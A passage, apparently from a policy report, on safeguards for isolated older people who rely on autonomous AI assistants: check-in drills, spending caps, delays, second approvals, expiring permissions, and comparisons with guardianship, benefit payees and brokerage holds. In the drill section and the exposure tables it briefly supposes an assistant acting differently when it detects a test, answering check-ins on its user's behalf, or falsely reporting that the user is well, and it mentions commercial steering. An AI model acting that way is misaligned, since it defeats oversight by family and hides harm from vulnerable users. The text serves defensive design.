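The user can test the arrangement by deliberately missing her check-ins while the assistant runs as usual. She has to agree to this, stay near a phone, and be able to call for help in a real emergency. The contacts should know that a drill will take place in the next month but not on which day. The monitoring service should know the day, so that nobody sends the police.

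The plan should stay on paper, because an assistant that finds "check-in drill" in the calendar may behave differently that day.

Suppose the 78-year-old presses her button at nine on Monday morning and then stops, and the rule sends an alert only after two misses. The alert goes out at nine on Wednesday. The neighbor is at work and doesn't read it until five. She then can't find the key, and the daughter gives her the door code at six. If the 78-year-old had collapsed just after Monday's check-in, she would have waited 57 hours, 48 of them before the alert went out and nine because of delays in responding to it. A second contact and a key on a labeled hook would probably save most of the nine. If the rule included a same-day phone call after a missed check-in, the alert would go out at ten on Tuesday, 23 hours sooner.

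Once inside, the neighbor should try to turn off the assistant, using written instructions that she has not seen that week. Unplugging the computer in the hall will not stop an agent that runs on a company's servers, so the instructions must explain how to get into the account or whom to call. Afterwards the family should check the messages the assistant sent during the two days. If it told anyone that its user was well, the drill has failed, even if the neighbor arrived on time.

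One successful drill is only modest evidence that the arrangement works. An arrangement that fails one time in ten will pass a single drill 90% of the time and five in a row 59% of the time. The drill is worth repeating every six months, and whenever a contact changes or the assistant gains access to another account or device.

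## Limiting what the assistant may do on its own

A check-in brings help sooner, but the assistant keeps its powers until someone arrives, and a user fooled by a swindler passes every check-in. Limits on what the assistant may do alone reduce both the daily loss and the number of days it continues. Courts, benefit agencies and brokerage firms already supervise people who manage someone else's affairs, and auditors have recorded where that supervision fails.

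### Guardians and the courts

In many US states, a court can appoint a guardian to make personal decisions for an adult who no longer can, and a conservator to manage that adult's money. The usual safeguards are annual reports, annual accounts and visits. Accounts can reveal missing money and visits can reveal neglect, but only if somebody reads the accounts and makes the visits.

In Texas, the Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes a review of 7,590 files, mostly from counties with the worst earlier results. Of the 4,669 cases that were still active, 34% broke the reporting rules. The reviewers found that 474 protected people had died, about one for every 16 files. For the year, they reported nine concerns about well-being and no fraud. There may have been little fraud, but checking whether a file contains the right papers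 would not find much of it.

New Jersey has an office that acts as guardian for incapacitated people aged 60 and over. Its policy recommends weekly visits to clients who live at home, monthly visits in assisted living and quarterly visits in nursing homes. The New Jersey State Auditor's *Office of the Public Guardian for Elderly Adults* describes a check of 25 clients, 11 of whom had required visits missing from their records. The gaps lasted from five months to two and a half years. Staff had made some of these visits without recording them. The sample can't be used to estimate a rate for all clients. During the longest gap, the care manager had phoned the nursing home, so the only information about the client came from the people whose care the visits were meant to check.

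The same office still held $16.9 million for 2,452 clients who had died, 201 of them more than ten years earlier. One couple's money should have gone to their daughter, who was also in the office's care and had $143 in her account.

Minnesota's courts rely mostly on complaints to oversee guardians, according to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025). One judicial officer told the auditors that "adults with no family or friends or unable to speak are very vulnerable". A former guardian and conservator recalled realizing "how easily I could manipulate my reporting". The evaluation covered guardians and not conservators, but a system that relies on complaints will protect isolated people least, whatever it supervises.

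### People who receive benefits for someone else

The US Social Security Administration appoints a representative payee to receive the benefits of someone who can't manage them. About 5.7 million payees handled $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025). Some payees must file an annual account, but spouses, custodial parents and some other relatives don't have to. Contractors visit certain types of payee every three or four years.

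The agency also takes reports of misuse, but its inspector general (SSA OIG) found that it often failed to follow them up. SSA OIG's *Allegations of Representative Payees' Misuse of Benefits* (2023) examined 100 pending allegations. Staff had not investigated 81 of them properly or had not documented doing so, while payments to the suspected payees continued for an average of 50 months. The software sent only one alert, when staff created a record.

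One of the agency's ten regions asked for a list of allegations more than a year old. That region had four undecided allegations from 2011 through 2022, while the other nine averaged 5,425. The region may have differed in other ways, but a list of overdue cases is a safeguard that takes very little effort.

People without relatives often have an organization as their payee, which manages their Social Security benefits for them. These organizations served about 952,000 people in 2018, according to Disability Scoop's *Watchdog Calls For Greater Oversight Of Those Managing Social Security Benefits*. Federal investigators described these beneficiaries as among the most vulnerable, partly because they lack family, and found the Social Security Administration lax about missing or problematic accounts.

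A death can also go unreported. One payee pleaded guilty to stealing over $100,000 meant for a beneficiary who had died, according to a news release from SSA OIG. She collected the payments from October 2022 through August 2025.

### Trusted contacts and holds at brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, has two rules that resemble what an assistant needs. Rule 4512 requires firms to invite each customer to name a trusted contact person, whom the firm can call if it is worried. Rule 2165 lets a firm hold a withdrawal by a customer aged 65 or over if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer, as JD Supra's *Updated FINRA Guidance Concerning the Protection of Senior Investors* explains.

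These rules can catch a large, unusual withdrawal before the money leaves the account. They are less useful against small, regular thefts, which may never look suspicious. Firms can also choose whether to place a hold, according to the law firm Ashurst.

InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* cites a 2024 survey in which 42% of investors had named a contact and just over half had not. Nearly half of those without a contact said they would name one if asked. Firms already have to offer the option, so many customers presumably never notice it on the form.

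FINRA sought comments in *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) and then proposed changes to both rules. It wants to extend the longest hold from 55 to 145 business days, or about 29 weeks, and to let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact". Its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (FINRA, 2026) proposes a new Rule 2166, which would allow shorter delays for suspected fraud against a wider range of customers.

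### Five limits for an assistant

The same methods can limit an assistant, as long as it can't change the limits itself. An instruction such as "never spend more than $100" is weak protection, because an assistant can lose it, as Summer Yue's assistant lost the order to wait. The bank can't enforce such an instruction either. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that an agent now logs in with its user's credentials and looks to the bank like the user.

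Families can already get a version of each limit, mostly from banks and other services rather than from the assistant's maker.

| Limit | What a family can use now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | A prepaid or virtual card with a set limit | Rent doesn't fit under a small daily cap |
| Delay | Trash folders that keep deleted mail for weeks, holds by brokers | Nobody may look before the delay ends |
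| Second approval | Accounts that need two signatures, at some banks | Requires a second person |
| Outside record | Duplicate statements or view-only access, at many banks | Covers only money |
| Expiring authority | A card or password that someone replaces on a fixed date | Someone has to remember |

Some assistants also ask for the user's approval before acting. This helps against simple errors, but not if the user is unconscious or deceived, or has granted an "always allow" permission, as Matt Robb did.

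#### Caps and delays

A prepaid card caps what the assistant can spend because it stops working when it is empty, but this cap does little if the assistant can also log in to the main account and top up the card. The safest arrangement for the 78-year-old is to keep her savings in an account the assistant has no password for and have the bank move a fixed amount to the card each day.

Delays suit actions that nobody can reverse, such as a transfer to a new recipient or the permanent deletion of mail. The right length depends on how often someone checks what the assistant has done. If the 78-year-old's daughter checks the account every seven days and the bank delays a transfer for three, she has a 43% chance of seeing it before it goes through. A seven-day delay would always include one of her checks.

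If nobody else reviews the delayed action, the delay only gives the user time to reconsider. That may be enough to stop a swindler who says the money must move today, but it doesn't help a user in a coma. The draft of Rule 2166 that Ashurst describes addresses this by requiring the firm to notify both the account holder and the trusted contact within two business days.

#### A second person's approval

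Approval by another person makes sense for rare and serious acts. For the 78-year-old, these could be any transfer above $500 or to a new recipient, a new door code, and any change to her outside contacts. An assistant usually can't change a will by itself, because most wills need a signature and witnesses. But it may be able to use a web form to change who inherits a pension or life insurance policy, and that choice normally overrides the will.

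The approver should not be the person who benefits or the one who runs the assistant. The New Jersey State Auditor criticized a similar overlap in the guardian's office, where three people with purchasing cards could also sign checks. No authorized person had approved any of the office's 232 card purchases in one month, and 99 lacked proof that the client had received the goods. A nephew who set up the 78-year-old's assistant is therefore a poor choice of approver. Her bank, her accountant or a friend who stands to inherit nothing would be better.

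#### Records that someone else holds

An assistant's own report of what it did may leave out errors, just as a guardian's may. A bank statement is better evidence because the bank produces it. An outsider checking the statement needs to see only the list of payments, not the user's messages, so the user loses little privacy.

Somebody also has to notice if a record is missing. The statement could go to the daughter on the first of each month, and if she hasn't confirmed by the tenth that she read it, a second person should get a reminder. This copies the overdue list that seems to have worked well in one Social Security region.

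#### Expiring authority

Expiring authority is permission to act that lapses unless the user renews it. Most permissions last until somebody cancels them, which is how a guardian's office could end up with open accounts for people who had been dead for ten years. With a 30-day limit, an assistant loses its access within 30 days of the user's death, even if nobody knows the user has died.

The user has to renew the assistant's access herself, on a device the assistant can't operate. Renewing should also take a little thought, because people soon learn to press "renew" without reading. The 78-year-old could renew access to her money every month and to her calendar every six months, when someone repeats the interview about who would notice her absence.

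Technical standards could make this easier. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would direct the US standards agency NIST to develop a standard for credentials that expire and that users can revoke. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the draft would not require companies to use the standard. They propose requiring companies to comply before they can register as trusted providers.

### The exposure of the imagined user

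If the assistant can log in to the 78-year-old's savings account and faces no limits, she could lose all $60,000 within minutes through a single mistaken transfer. She could lose even more if the assistant can borrow in her name.

Suppose the assistant can spend only from a card with a $100 daily cap, which resets at midnight. Its user presses a check-in button at nine every morning, and the card stops working after two misses in a row. If she collapses just before nine on Tuesday, the second miss comes at nine on Wednesday. By then the assistant can have spent both days' caps, a loss of up to $200. If she collapses just after nine on Monday, it can also spend Monday's $100, which brings the maximum to $300.

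This works only if the assistant pauses when she doesn't answer. The exposure is much larger if she keeps answering or if the assistant answers for her.

| What happens | Without limits | With the cap, the pause and a 30-day expiry |
|---|---|---|
| She collapses and the check-in works | $60,000 | $200 to $300 |
| She collapses and the assistant answers the check-ins | $60,000 | Up to $3,100 |
| A swindler fools her, and her daughter reads each monthly statement | $60,000 | Up to about $3,100 |
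| A swindler fools her, and nobody reads the statements | $60,000 | $60,000 after 600 days |

The figure in the second row is $3,100 because a 30-day period can touch 31 calendar days. In the last row, the expiry date doesn't help because she still trusts the swindler and renews the permission each month. The cap then only slows the loss, although a bank clerk or a visitor might ask a question during those 600 days.

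A spending cap doesn't limit what the assistant can do with the heating or the door lock, but similar limits could be built into those devices. The thermostat could reject any setting below 62°F, and the lock could accept new codes only from its own keypad.

### When a pause does harm

Pausing an assistant can hurt a user who depends on it. If the pause begins just after the assistant has turned the heating down for the night, the house stays cold. If the rent is due that day, it goes unpaid. The pause may also be a mistake, since the two-miss rule could raise about six false alarms a year for someone whose lapses come in runs.

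If each mistaken pause lasts three days and the assistant reorders a heart drug every 30 days, about one pause in ten will fall on an order date. With six mistaken pauses a year, the 78-year-old would miss an order about once every 20 months, even though nothing had been wrong with her or the assistant.

Social Security has a pause of this kind. When a payee dies or proves unsuitable, the agency may suspend the benefits until it finds a replacement, and should then pay what it withheld. SSA OIG's *Benefits Withheld Pending the Selection of a Representative Payee* (2025) examined 100 people whose benefits were withheld this way and found that staff had not followed the rules for paying 46 of them. In 43 of those cases, the money had stayed unpaid for an average of 51 months after the agency resumed or ended the person's benefits.

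In 39 of the 43 cases, the agency had withheld the money because the payee had died, and its software did not send reminders about payments withheld for that reason. The payee was also the person most likely to have complained about the pause. Three of the four recommended fixes were still open in January 2026, according to SSA OIG's *Office of the Inspector General Audit Recommendations that Had Not Been Implemented* (2026).

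Brokers worry about long holds too. InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026) reports that the trade group supports short holds but warns that long ones could lock older customers out of their accounts. The group has its own interest in the proposal because its members would have to administer the holds, but someone who can't access their savings for 29 weeks could lose their home.

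A pause therefore needs a named person responsible for ending it, who is reminded daily until they do. The user also needs a quick way to end a mistaken pause, such as a phone call to the check-in service.

### Listing the essential functions

The person who sets up the assistant can make the list of essential functions from the user's calendar and three months of bank statements. For each item, they ask what would happen if it stopped for a week. If that could leave the user cold, ill, hungry, homeless or unable to call for help, the item belongs on the list.

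The best way to protect an essential function is to make it work without the assistant. A bank can pay the rent by standing order, and a thermostat can follow its own schedule. Both then keep working if the assistant is paused or the company that runs it loses power.

| Function | What continues during a pause | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | The thermostat's own schedule | Changes by the assistant |
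| Rent and utilities | Bank payments to the usual recipients, up to a set amount | New recipients, larger amounts |
| Medicine | The pharmacy's automatic refills | Cancellations, new drugs |
| Food | One fixed weekly order | Everything else from the shop |
| Phone and check-in service | Payment from an account the assistant can't use | Nothing |
| Door lock | Existing keys and codes | New codes |
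| Warnings to outside contacts | All of them | Nothing |

The set amount for utilities could be last winter's highest bill plus 20%. These payments don't count toward the $200 to $300, because they go to people she really owes money to.

Payments that continue after a user dies can also hide the death from outsiders, but they probably delay its discovery only a little, since unpaid rent prompted none of the reports in the Japanese autopsy study.

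The list will have gaps, and a trial is the easiest way to find them. The 78-year-old could switch the assistant off for a week while she is well and note what goes wrong. She can then decide whether each problem, such as the trash not going out, matters to her.

### What the law requires

#### Death and incapacity

Under US common law, a human agent's authority normally ends when the agent learns that the person they act for has died or lost mental capacity. The main exception is a durable power of attorney, a document that lets the agent keep acting after the person loses capacity, until the person dies.

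An AI assistant doesn't fit these rules well. The law treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, so there is no agent whose authority could end. An assistant that pays a bill the day after its user dies is legally more like a standing order that nobody has cancelled. Banks may also keep processing payments for a while, because under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted with variations, a customer's death doesn't end a bank's authority to pay until the bank knows about it.

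The companies may also not know that a user has died. Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025), in *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, asked two chatbots what happens to a dead user's account. Replika replied that it had no reliable way to verify a death. ChatGPT's reply indicated that someone with access to the account could delete its history without proving that the user had died. These results are preliminary and concern data rather than an assistant's power to act, and a chatbot can be wrong about its own company's procedures.

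Until the law is clearer, the user could state in a power of attorney who may use or turn off the assistant if she loses capacity, and tell her executor in her will that the assistant exists. Neither document helps until somebody knows she is ill or dead, so the assistant's permissions still need an expiry date.

#### Agents, trustees and the duty of loyalty

Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, argues in *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that OpenClaw's agents resemble trustees. A trustee has standing authority, uses their own judgment, owes loyalty to a beneficiary and may have to answer to people who never appointed them. OpenClaw's agents also act continuously and at their own discretion, but nobody can sue them, they hold no legal title to property, and their "fiduciary duty" is only a text instruction that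 no court can enforce.

Comparing an assistant to a human trustee is useful mainly because it shows what recourse the user lacks. A beneficiary can sue a trustee who empties an account and may get the money back, but a user whose assistant does the same has to find a company or a person to blame.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose placing a four-part duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. The companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and would not let it steer users toward the companies' own products in ways that materially harm those users. They would use a user's data only to carry out that user's instructions, unless the user agreed to other uses. They would also need the user's explicit consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

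Such a duty would address the sponsored flights and payday loans in the experiments on commercial steering. It would help less with a misread invoice, because an honest mistake is not disloyal. It is also unclear who counts as the deployer when a daughter installs a free program such as OpenClaw on her mother's computer.

Enforcement would be hardest for isolated users. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect private lawsuits to achieve little, because users can't see most breaches and each one costs them a small amount. They want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. But a company can report only the incidents it knows about, and an isolated user may have nobody who would tell the company about one.

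#### Companion chatbots in California and New York

Two state laws deal with chatbots that offer companionship. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also publish and follow a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

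New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a similar procedure for suicide and self-harm. It also requires a reminder that the companion is not human, given at the start of a conversation and every three hours during long ones.

Both laws rely on what a user writes, so they don't require the company to act when a user goes silent, and neither requires it to alert a friend or relative. They also define companion chatbots by the relationships they offer and exclude various practical tools, so an assistant that mostly pays bills may fall outside them even if its user talks to it every evening.

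#### Whether any rule mentions isolation

None of these rules makes protection depend on isolation. FINRA's holds depend on age or impairment, the appointment of guardians and payees depends on incapacity, and the two chatbot laws apply to users whether or not they are isolated. New Jersey's visiting schedule comes closest, since clients living at home should be visited about 13 times as often as clients in nursing homes. It provides more supervision where fewer other people are around to notice a problem, though it doesn't measure isolation.

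### The people who gain most from help

Limits on an assistant may hurt the people they are meant to protect. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people rise with the control they hand over, but accept that more autonomous systems can offer more assistance. A housebound man with no relatives may gain more from an assistant than anyone else, and so may lose the most when it is limited.

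A rule that requires a second person's approval is hardest on users who have nobody to ask. Suppose a housebound man's assistant can spend no more than $100 without such approval, and his boiler fails on a Saturday. The repair costs $700 and nobody can approve it, so he waits in the cold until Monday. A woman with the same cap could ask a son who lives nearby to approve the payment or lend her a heater.

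This objection is strong against refusing such people an assistant or setting limits with no way around them, but weaker against limits with exceptions planned in advance. While he is well, the man could approve one heating engineer for repairs of up to $1,000. For other large payments, a paid service could call him on a landline and release the money after he answers. A swindler could still coach him through that call, but the risk is far smaller than if his whole account were left open.

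A competent adult should also be able to raise the limits. A good compromise is for increases to take effect after a week and decreases at once. The delay would inconvenience someone who has honestly changed their mind, but it would seriously hinder a scam caller who needs the money before the victim talks to anyone.

### Limits for isolated users or for everyone

A company or charity could apply these limits only to isolated users, which would spare most people the inconvenience. But this would depend on a screening test that is often wrong, and it would create a record of which users have nobody. It would also give people a reason to lie, because if admitting that nobody visits means losing access to their own money, many people will name a relative they haven't seen in years.

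Giving everyone the same defaults avoids these problems and still works if a user becomes isolated overnight. The cost depends on the limit. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, screening would leave 725 people without limits, including 25 isolated users it missed. In the simple model, fraudulent invoices cost an isolated user an expected $120 a year and anyone else $4, so the 725 would lose an expected $5,800 a year (25 × $120 + 700 × $4).

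If a second person had to approve three payments a month for each of these users, at two minutes per payment, the approvals would take 870 hours a year and save at most $5,800, or less than $7 per hour of work. Setting a $100 daily cap would take perhaps ten minutes per user, or about 121 hours in all. The cap would cut a loss of $400 a day by three quarters and save about $4,350 in the first year, or $36 per hour of work, and it would need little time after that.

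These figures are invented and cover only one kind of fraud, but the difference between the two limits is large enough to be informative. Caps, delays, outside records and expiry dates are easy enough to use that they can be the default for every user, who can then relax them. A second person's approval takes more time and should be reserved for a few serious acts, such as changing an outside contact or moving savings.

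Identical limits are not always fair. Mitchell and colleagues warn that treating everyone the same can disadvantage people who need more help. A well-connected user can phone a friend when a default gets in the way, but the housebound man can't. Although his limits are the same as everyone else's, he should get more help setting up his exceptions. A volunteer might spend an hour going over the list of essential functions and the heating engineer's number with him, and five minutes with a user whose son lives next door.
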